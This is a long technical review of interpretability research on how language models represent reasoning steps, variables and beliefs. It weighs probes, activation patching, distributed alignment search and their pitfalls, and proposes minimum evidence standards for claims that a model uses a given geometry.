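In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B write their own solutions to problems: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The problems came mainly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The researchers prompted the models to begin each step with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They then took the activation at the token just before each marker and trained a linear probe to recognize each step number.

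The later steps became easier to tell apart in deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer was between 58 and 77 percent, depending on the model, and passed 90 percent only after layer 6. Step 1 was recognizable at every layer, but the token before it is the end of the prompt. The base model already had these regions, and probes trained on one version of the model usually reached at least 90 percent accuracy on another. Training on written reasoning mainly made the end of a solution recognizable at earlier layers. At the lowest layer, the probe for the point just before the final answer was over 99 percent accurate in the model trained this way, compared with 93 percent in the base model and 80 percent in the instruction-trained one.

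To check whether the probes depended on the format, Sun and colleagues asked the instruction-trained model only to think step by step. About a third of its solutions used paragraphs, plain lines or numbered lists instead of "Step" markers. On these, the original probes still reached at least 84 percent accuracy at their best layers, compared with 59 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained on GSM8K also worked on harder math and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so neither the exact wording nor the topic explains the regions.

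Sun and colleagues interpret the regions as progress through the reasoning, but a running count of paragraphs, or just the distance from the start of the text, could give much the same result. The transfer between models also fits a count better than a measure of the remaining work. A typical solution had four steps in the instruction-trained model and six in the base model, so the third step is equally far from the start in both but closer to the answer in the instruction-trained model.

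### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Correct and incorrect solutions moved similar distances at the start but differed more at the end. In the last layer of the instruction-trained model, the average distance from step 1 to step 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. From the last step to the answer marker, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

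A classifier that used the late part of the path had an AUC of 0.85 for predicting whether the answer would be correct. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used only the number of steps or logit-lens readings scored 0.65 and 0.77, respectively. The path classifier's score barely changed when the researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions by length, so it was not just detecting long solutions.

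It is less clear that the path matters here. A classifier that used only the final activation before the answer marker scored 0.86, slightly more than one that also used the movement before it. By that point the model has written out its calculation, so either classifier could be detecting a mistake already in the text. The incorrect solutions probably also come from harder problems on average. When Sun and colleagues applied a predictor trained on GSM8K to other problems, its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder math and 0.64 on MMLU, a much larger drop than for the step probes.

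Other studies report that wrong answers come from paths that bend more, but length alone can produce this pattern. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks over several turns with a user and sometimes with software tools. Failed attempts were longer because of retries and stalls, and the researchers point out that longer paths are more curved and more spread out whether or not the reasoning is sound. They therefore measured one activation per turn and compared attempts turn by turn. Failed attempts still reversed direction more, although the difference in average cosine was only 0.03 to 0.15.

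Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, found that correct reasoning covers more distance and bends less. They define distance as the length of a straight line from start to finish divided by the number of tokens, so a longer chain scores lower even if it ends in the same place. On GSM8K, with a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, their method reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary linear probe. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their method reached 0.83 and the probe reached 0.76.

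### Model size, subject and the zigzag

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on more than 25,000 solutions in law, science, code and math. The main claim is that a larger model reorganizes its reasoning in some fields but not in others. In law, the number of principal components needed to cover 95 percent of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. The number fell by 20 percent in code, hardly changed in science (237 to 235), and stayed at 501 in math.

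Anderson computed these numbers from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they measure how much the model's representations of the questions vary, not the paths its reasoning takes. The number 501 also appears for three of the eight combinations of field and model, which may point to a limit in the calculation. The fields also differ in number of examples and answer format, so we can't attribute the differences in their numbers to the kind of reasoning.

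Anderson's other main finding does concern the path from token to token. The average cosine between successive velocities was about −0.4 in every field and both models. Anderson suggests that this "zigzag" comes from attention and MLPs pushing in opposing directions, but successive activations that were unrelated to each other would give a similar value. Suppose a, b and c are independent random points with average zero and roughly equal length L, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their dot products are close to zero, so the velocities b − a and c − b have a dot product of about −L². Each velocity has length of about √2 × L, which makes the cosine about −0.5.

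### Results that come and go

Chun and colleagues avoided many of these problems by comparing activations from the same point in texts with the same layout. They used 256 identically structured expressions and grouped them by whether a given operation came out true or false. Their measure, manifold capacity, is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the two groups after a random projection. Capacity is therefore 0.2 for groups that need 10 dimensions and 0.05 for groups that need 40.

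The capacity for each operation rose as the model worked on it, peaked just before the model wrote the result, and then fell back. It rose again, less sharply, when a later operation needed that result. The accuracy of linear probes, however, stayed above 90 percent while the model worked through the next two operations. Chun and colleagues infer that the model retains old results but makes only the ones in use easy to separate, which leaves room for other information.

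Position, sentence form and topic are the same for the true and false groups, so they can't produce these peaks. It is harder to rule out the words already written as a cause. The model normally copies the inputs of an operation, such as "True and False", onto the line before the result. The researchers had it write fifteen asterisks there instead, and the capacity for the inputs still rose at the right moment. But the model had written those values earlier in the text, so it could still retrieve them through attention.

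The peaks also appeared when Ministral read a description of an applicant and decided whether the person met a set of criteria, even when it wrote its reasoning in free prose. In the logic task, the direction that separated true from false for an operation's left-hand input was similar across operations, and so was the direction for the right-hand input. This fits with each input role having its own subspace. The direction for the result was not similar across operations.

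The table shows which alternative explanations the designs address.

| Finding | Position or length | Sentence form | Topic | Words already written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity follows logic (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Each step has a region (Sun and colleagues) | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Late path predicts correctness (Sun and colleagues) | Yes, for length | No | No | No |
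| Capacity peaks when needed (Chun and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### Passing vectors instead of words

Some models reason without words, which avoids confusing a path with its words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, describes a model that can use its last activation directly as the next input between steps. It can do this instead of choosing a token and looking up its embedding, so it doesn't have to pick one word.

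In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Hanlin Zhu and colleagues argued that one such vector can hold several search paths at once. Suppose a map has one-way roads from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and each place has its own direction, orthogonal to the others. A written search might go from A to B to D and then have to go back and try C. A search with vectors can go from A to B + C, and then to D + E, which covers every place two roads away. Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can search this way.

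The sum D + E is enough to determine whether E is reachable from A, but it doesn't record that the route to E went through C. Describing the route takes more information, as with the bindings discussed earlier. The path's velocity is also harder to use, because the change from B + C to D + E is the sum of two moves on different routes and matches neither of them. The proof shows what such a transformer can do, but it doesn't establish that models which write in words search several routes in the same way.

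### Steering the length and the answer

To test whether the geometry affects the outcome, Sun and colleagues intervened on the instruction-trained model. They computed the average difference between the activation just before the answer marker and those before the earlier steps. Adding this vector shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. Small pushes changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, but strong ones made the model repeat itself. The vector therefore influences when the model stops reasoning, but these results don't show that it affects what the model concludes.

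Extra reasoning can change answers for better or worse. Accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points when Sun and colleagues inserted "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer, but by 0.7 points when they inserted it only in solutions their classifier predicted were wrong. Liang and colleagues used their path measures to decide when an agent should think for longer, and its success rate on simulated customer-service tasks rose from 24.1 to 39.6 percent. Because they did not edit any activations, this result shows that the measures are useful as a warning sign, but not that the shape of the path causes the failures.

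In another experiment, Sun and colleagues changed answers by editing the path directly. They averaged the activations from correct solutions to get an "ideal" position for each step. When a new solution strayed too far from these positions, they pushed its activation back toward them. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on seven-step problems, with almost no change on shorter ones. These percentages would fit groups of 171 and 65 problems, in which case the combined gain would be 18 more correct answers. The researchers compared the results with no steering but not with equally large random pushes, so some of the gain could come from disturbing solutions that were already going wrong.

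The ideal position for a given step is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. Pushing a solution toward that position may help the model finish its own calculation, but it can't direct the model to a particular conclusion the way replacing Texas with California did.

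## Does the model use the geometry that researchers find?

Directions, circles, role subspaces and paths can all exist in the same activations, so finding one of them doesn't rule out the others. The views conflict when someone claims that a particular shape helps produce the model's answer. A probe can't show whether it does. An intervention gives better evidence, but a patch that changes the answer as predicted may do so through some other mechanism.

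### What a successful probe leaves open

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that takes a number x, stores it as three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. A probe on the first hidden number recovers x perfectly, but changing that number has no effect on the output.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their control task used the same 45 tags but assigned each word one at random, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The activations can't contain these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on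 the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden numbers | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden numbers | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large MLP could have got most of its score by memorizing. Which layer looks better also depends on the measure. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

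*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticizes this control task. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal probe for the task would therefore just memorize each word's tag, and the task has little in common with natural language.

Researchers still use control tasks, for example Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and noted which ones led to the right answer. On new questions, linear probes could tell the helpful activations from the unhelpful ones, with an average AUC of 0.84 across 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers built a separate direction for each question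 and rotated the model's activation toward it, accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent. The average of these directions over a task left it at 46 percent. A probe can thus find a difference that many questions share, even though the shared direction doesn't improve the answers. (The 85 percent overstates what the model can do alone, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the activations.)

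Even a selective probe shows only what the activations contain. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers trained on nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and the last bracket still open. Removing the subspaces for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the last open bracket ruined it. Probes alone would have suggested that all three variables matter. However, removing a subspace and blocking attention are different interventions, so their effects aren't fully comparable, and the model might hold spare copies of the depth.

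*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe of true and false statements. It split the probe into features from a sparse autoencoder and found that the features best aligned with the probe's weights are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behavior. Features chosen partly by their activation statistics flipped the behavior in 17.6 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as those chosen by alignment alone.

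### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a subspace by its effect on the output. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used it to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They searched for a subspace that represents the starting month, which is August in this example.

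1. Write down an algorithm that the model might follow, and choose one of its variables. Here the algorithm adds an offset to a month, and the variable is the month.
2. Pair two prompts and work out what the algorithm would answer if the variable came from the other prompt. If "two months after April" takes its month from "six months after October", the answer should be two months after October, or December.
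3. Choose k orthogonal directions at one layer and token position. Replace the first prompt's projections on these directions with those of the other prompt.
4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with "December". Over many pairs, gradient descent adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make the predicted answer more likely.
5. Test the directions on new pairs. The share of pairs that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

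As a formula, the swap is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two prompts and the columns of R are the k directions. This is equivalent to rotating the axes, exchanging k coordinates and rotating back, so people often say that DAS learns a rotation. Turning king into queen by exchanging the gender coordinate is the same operation with an axis chosen by hand.

At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could swap the month or the offset with more than 95 percent accuracy. After that MLP, accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points for swapping the month but reached 100 percent for swapping the answer. The MLP therefore seems to combine the month and the offset. These results show where the information is, but not its shape. The best subspaces for weekdays had eight dimensions, and seven points span at most six,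 so the subspaces could hold any arrangement of the days.

### A circle the model doesn't use for adding

Engels and colleagues argued that circles of weekdays and months are the basic unit of computation in such problems. If so, the model might add six months to August by moving halfway around the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the month's token. But at the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer was already available after layer 18.

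At layer 18, the model computes an ordinary sum. August is the eighth month, so "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. To test this, Feucht and colleagues patched activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered "February". When they patched activations from the month questions into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. These patches produced the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, in more than 60 percent of cases and never produced a month.

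The strongest evidence against a rotation comes from sums that differ by 12. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 are the same point, because both mean September. The patches gave different numbers for the two, so layer 18 still distinguished them. Even when the model answered wrongly, as it did for "twenty months after October", the patches recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions, which shows that the model could add but failed to convert the result into a month.

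The addition does involve circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in the helix of whole numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86 percent. Probes for these circles, fitted on ordinary sums, could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. To steer them, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully control the answer.

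The finding is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, in which changing the day's position on its circle changed the answer. The circle may identify the day for a later step that converts the day to a number. The seven separate spokes that Gupta and colleagues found would identify it equally well. We can therefore reasonably say that the model uses the circle to identify the day, but not that it adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, and they haven't yet explained how the model gets from 14 to February.

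Experiments on small networks had already shown that arranging embeddings in a circle doesn't determine which algorithm a network uses. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained two types of network to add numbers modulo 59, and both usually arranged their embeddings in a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles on the circle, which requires multiplication. The Pizza algorithm also starts from a circle but relies on absolute values.

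### A patch that opens a dormant route

DAS judges a subspace by its effect on the output, which can also mislead. The network with hidden numbers (x, 0, x) still outputs twice the second number plus the third. Suppose we run it on the input 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from the input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5).

| Direction we patch | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
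| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The third number carries the signal, so patching it gives 5. Patching the first or second number alone doesn't change the output, but patching along (1, 1, 0), the direction that mixes them equally, also gives 5. The first number differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0 when the network runs normally. Patching along the mixed direction uses the difference in the first number to move the second away from 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch activates a dormant route instead of revealing the one the network uses.

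They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone, the model has to supply the name "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. DAS nevertheless found a direction in this MLP's hidden activations that seemed to carry the position. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 percent means that the preference reversed on average.

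| What the researchers patched | Whole component | Learned direction | Learned direction without its inactive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The inactive part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect later computation. It can be large in an MLP. The MLP here uses a matrix to turn 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on this inactive part. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its inactive part, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the position. They also argue that a dormant route can explain why editing a fact in a layer's weights sometimes works even when the layer doesn't store that fact.

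In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

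The small network illustrates the problem with the definition. We could describe its hidden space with axes along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1), which are also at right angles. The axis along (1, 1, 0), which looked illusory before, now carries the whole signal. The one along (1, −1, 2) varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the one along (−1, 1, 1) could affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about their example, but answer that in a real model, such a change of axes would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The case for calling a direction illusory is therefore strongest when there is independent evidence about which components perform the computation, as there was for GPT-2.

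### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream changed the preference by 140.7 percent, while patching the whole residual stream at that position changed it by 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if later layers respond approximately linearly to the patch, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

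The small network is exactly linear, so we can check this. Replacing all three hidden numbers raises the output from 1 to 5, a change of 4. Patching along (1, 1, 0) contributes 4 and the third number contributes another 4, so the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0), must contribute −4. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect can find one at roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which raises the output by 8.3, more than twice the effect of replacing all three numbers.

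DAS often uses a training objective that rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz used it to learn a direction in the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. On a set of movie reviews, patching along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When the researchers changed the objective to match the effect of the whole patch, the learned direction's effect came close to that target across fourteen models.

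In earlier layers, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most of the locations tested, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect. The extra effect came mostly through attention. Published results show the same pattern. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-activation patching. People had interpreted this gap as a sign that DAS finds causes especially well.

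Tanyel and Ayvaz show that an oversized effect is not evidence of a cleaner representation. It doesn't prove that a direction is wrong either, and it may help someone who only wants to steer the model. Accuracy can hide an oversized effect because it only measures whether the answer changed. If patching the whole activation already changes the answer, a learned direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

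### When the map does the calculation

DAS looks only for linear subspaces, though swapping a variable doesn't require them to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and three co-authors show that without this limit, researchers can align a network with almost any algorithm.

Suppose someone claims that a network adds two numbers, and tests this by taking the first number from the input (1, 2) and the second from (3, 4). The predicted answer is 1 + 4 = 5. A sufficiently flexible map can send the pair "1 and 4" to any activation that makes the network output 5. The map has then done the addition, so we learn nothing from the swap about how the network adds.

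An alignment is therefore evidence only if we also assume something about the geometry, such as that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces. This assumption leaves DAS less room to solve the task itself, roughly as using a small probe did in Hewitt and Liang's work. It isn't a complete safeguard. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that, according to Sutter and colleagues, even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy and may also be learning the task.

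Dropping the assumption that representations are linear makes the test too easy, but keeping it can hide nonlinear ones, such as the onion code, in which several positions share one axis at different scales. Researchers can test for curved or layered representations while avoiding this problem if they specify the map in advance. For example, they could fix the shape and spacing of a circle using some of its values and test swaps on the rest, which would leave the map little freedom to learn the task.

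### Claims that could turn out false

Two critiques from September 2026 concern the claims rather than the methods. Lee and colleagues argue that "are concepts linear?" isn't a well-defined question. Someone who claims only that some concepts are directions can answer any counterexample by saying that concept isn't one of them. Also, by the time researchers have studied one language model, others have replaced it, whereas the universe stays the same while physicists collect evidence.

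Their remedy is to specify the model, location, concept and data for each claim, along with how errors are scored and the largest acceptable error. By their definition, a model *forms* a linear representation if some weighted sum of the activation's components predicts the concept within that error. It *uses* the representation if a specified intervention on the representation changes the output as a change in the concept should.

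This definition makes a claim testable, but it doesn't exclude the dormant route. In the small network, the direction (1, 1, 0) meets both parts of the definition, because x can be read from the projection onto it and patching it gives the predicted output. The definition therefore needs a further condition on how the intervention works. Researchers also have to set the error limit before the experiment, because almost any result can pass if they choose the limit afterward.

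The best defense of the broader hypothesis is that a generalization can be useful without being a single testable claim. The direction for gender in layer 15 of one model would be of little interest if it told us nothing about other models. Changing the definition of a concept can also lead to a discovery, as it did when researchers probed the Othello network for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This defense is convincing if each new definition leads to a prediction that could fail, and if researchers report how many concepts they tried. Lee and colleagues themselves consider it an open problem why some concepts are linear in some places and not in others.

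### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true

Yao and colleagues ask whether the same claims depend on the choice of coordinates. An activation is a list of numbers relative to some choice of axes and units. If a claim would be false under a different choice, it is partly about the choice. They therefore want researchers to state in each study which changes of coordinates they treat as harmless. The table lists some common quantities.

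| Change of coordinates | What it preserves | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Any reversible linear map, plus a shift | Whether offsets are equal; the dimension of a subspace | Angles; the order of principal components |
| Rotation and equal scaling in every direction, plus a shift | Also angles between directions, and the leading principal components | Lengths; the size of a steering vector |
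| Rotation, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances | Individual coordinates |

Stretching the gender axis in the king–queen example changed probe weights and steering vectors in opposite ways because they are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe converts displacements into readings, much as a price per meter converts a distance into a price. Their directions therefore can't be compared directly.

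Steering with probe weights also has a practical drawback. A linear classifier uses some of its weights to cancel unrelated variation, so the weight vector generally doesn't point from one class to the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from average activations for this reason.

Because of the model's architecture, some changes to the geometry of its representations don't affect its output. An attention head compares a query q with a key k only through their dot product, so we can apply any reversible linear transformation to the queries as long as we transform the keys to compensate. For example, suppose the query is (1, 2) and the keys are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The keys are at right angles, and their scores are 3 and 1. If we multiply the query's first number by 10 and divide the keys' first numbers by 10, the query becomes (10, 2) and the keys become (0.1, 1) and (−0.1,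 1). The scores are still 3 and 1, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the cosine between the keys has gone from 0 to 0.98. We therefore can't use the angle between the keys to infer what the model computes.

Many models encode position by rotating their queries and keys. This leaves fewer ways to change those vectors without changing the function the model computes, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining changes can generally still alter angles. They give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting keys according to their cosine similarity and so could delete different tokens in two models that compute the same function. KeyDiff may still work well in practice, but the angles can't explain why. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to reject angles there.

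The strongest objection, which Yao and colleagues discuss, is that training produces one specific set of weights, so the angles in that model are real facts about the model people use, even if other weights would have behaved identically. They accept this, but say that a researcher who wants to claim more must show that the same geometry appears in other training runs. This seems right, because someone steering a single model can rely on its geometry, but that geometry alone doesn't show that language models in general keep certain concepts orthogonal.

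Another objection is that this only relabels assumptions researchers already make. Yao and colleagues respond with the example of the dispute over orthogonal concepts, in which critics found that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too. Once both sides state which inner product they use, they can ask whether it would make any set of concepts look orthogonal.

### The minimum evidence for use

Before claiming that a model uses a direction, subspace or path, a study should do at least the following:

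- Name the model, layer, token position, concept and data, and say in advance what result would count as failure. If the claim involves angles or lengths, also name the rule for measuring them.
- Show that a probe works on new inputs and beats a control that measures how much the probe could learn by itself.
- Change only the proposed geometry and predict the exact new answer, on inputs that played no part in finding it. The change should leave unrelated answers alone.
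- Compare the effect with that of equally large random changes and with a patch of the whole activation. If a part does more than the whole, find out what the rest of the activation was doing.
- Check that the intervention works through a route that is active in normal runs. In an MLP, this includes removing the part of the direction that the output ignores and repeating the patch.
- Say what the model uses the geometry for. A patch of the weekday circle can show that later layers read the day from it, but a claim about addition also needs evidence from the layer where the model adds.

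To show that a model uses a path, researchers have to change an early step and find that the later steps change to match, along with the final answer. If they only find that the answer changes, the early step could be influencing it directly, without the rest of the path playing any part.

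## Experiments that can tell directions, subspaces and paths apart

Suppose a text leaves open whether Ana has moved to Rome and whether Ben has. The table shows two beliefs a reader could hold.

| Belief | Both moved | Only Ana | Only Ben | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unlinked | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under both beliefs, the probability that Ana has moved is one half, and the same is true for Ben. If the reader then learns that Ana has moved, the probability that Ben has moved rises to one under the linked belief but stays at one half under the unlinked belief.

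Separate records lose the connection, as with the rain and the wet street. A record with one number per person contains (0.5, 0.5) under either belief. The probabilities of the four cases add up to 1, so a joint record needs three numbers. The third number could be the probability that both moved minus the product of the two separate probabilities, which is 0.25 for the linked belief and 0 for the unlinked one.

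Joint and separate records have different shapes. All possible joint beliefs fill a tetrahedron, with certainty about one of the four cases at each corner. The beliefs in which knowing Ana's move doesn't help predict Ben's form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron, and this surface spans all three dimensions. Separate records represent these same beliefs as a flat square. Researchers can therefore tell the records apart even if the model never has to link the two moves, because activations would vary in three dimensions for a joint record and two for separate ones.

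Changing one fact also has a different effect in the tetrahedron than in the square. Let the corners of the tetrahedron be (1, 0, 0, 0) for both, (0, 1, 0, 0) for only Ana, (0, 0, 1, 0) for only Ben and (0, 0, 0, 1) for neither. Moving Ana to Rome then adds (1, 0, −1, 0) if Ben is there and (0, 1, 0, −1) if he isn't. These two vectors are at right angles, whereas in the square Ana's move adds the same vector in both cases.

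### Beliefs about a hidden machine

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers track beliefs about the process that produces their training data. They generated the data with hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each step. One of these models, Mess3, has three states and three tokens (A, B and C). With the settings from a later experiment, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2.

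An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each state is. The belief starts at one third for each state, and after the token A it is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Another A changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B would change it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). As a formula, the update is

new belief = bT(x) / (sum of the entries of bT(x))

where b is the old belief and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x. Every sequence of tokens leads to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For Mess3, these points form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales.

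The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional final activations. They found a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression put every point at the center of the triangle, so the regression alone couldn't have produced the fractal.

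In Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token probabilities, so the model could be representing only those probabilities. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, which makes it possible to test this. Distances between the model's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The beliefs weren't readable from the last layer, where only information about the next token is needed, but a regression on all layers together recovered them.

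Similar results exist for ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B prompts consisting only of tokens from a hidden Markov model, with no further training. Linear probes could read the beliefs from its activations and fitted them much better than random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

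### Five factors behind each token

These experiments used one hidden machine at a time, so they couldn't show whether a model keeps several beliefs separate. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five machines, which they call factors. Three were copies of Mess3, and the other two were Bloch Walks. A Bloch Walk has no finite set of hidden states, but a belief about its state takes two numbers to describe, as it does for Mess3.

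At each step, each Mess3 factor emits one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk factor emits one of four. The researchers gave each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations its own token. For example, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 could become token 308. The model receives only the sequence of tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one combines five symbols.

If the model tracks each factor separately, its activations should vary in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If it represents the factors jointly, the three coordinates per factor multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 reduces this to 242 dimensions. The researchers counted the principal components needed to cover 95 percent of the variance. That count should be 10 if the representation is factored and 135 if it is joint.

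The count began at about 100 in an untrained transformer and settled at 11 during training. This model's activations had only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint representation, so a lack of room could explain the low count. But models whose activations had 480 numbers also ended up close to the factored prediction.

To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied that factor's symbols while holding the other four factors fixed. The five sets of activations needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they shared few directions. This doesn't show that the subspaces are orthogonal, because two lines at 45 degrees also share no direction. The theory predicts two components per factor, and a separate measure of overlap between the factors' two main components fell sharply during training.

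The output layer may explain part of this result. When the factors are independent, the probability of token 308 is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's token scores are also on a logarithmic scale, and each is a dot product with the last activation. To get every score right, the model needs at most two numbers for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor, or 12 in total. An accurate model therefore does not need 242 dimensions at its last layer, where the researchers made their main measurements. Factors whose beliefs affect only later tokens, as in the process with the three bits, would be a harder test.

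### Dependence that disappears once the tokens are known

The researchers then linked the factors in a chain, so the symbol from one factor determined which rules the next one followed. The factors were no longer independent, but the trained model again needed only about 10 dimensions.

Separate subspaces are enough here because each token reveals all five symbols. An observer who has seen the symbol from one factor knows which rules the next factor followed, and can update the belief about that factor without consulting the other beliefs. In the notation for tensor products,

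(b₁ ⊗ b₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = b₁T₁ ⊗ b₂T₂

so two beliefs that start out separate stay separate as long as each token's effect is also a product. Dependence between parts of the world therefore doesn't by itself call for a joint representation. A joint representation is necessary only if the parts are still dependent after the model has taken the tokens into account.

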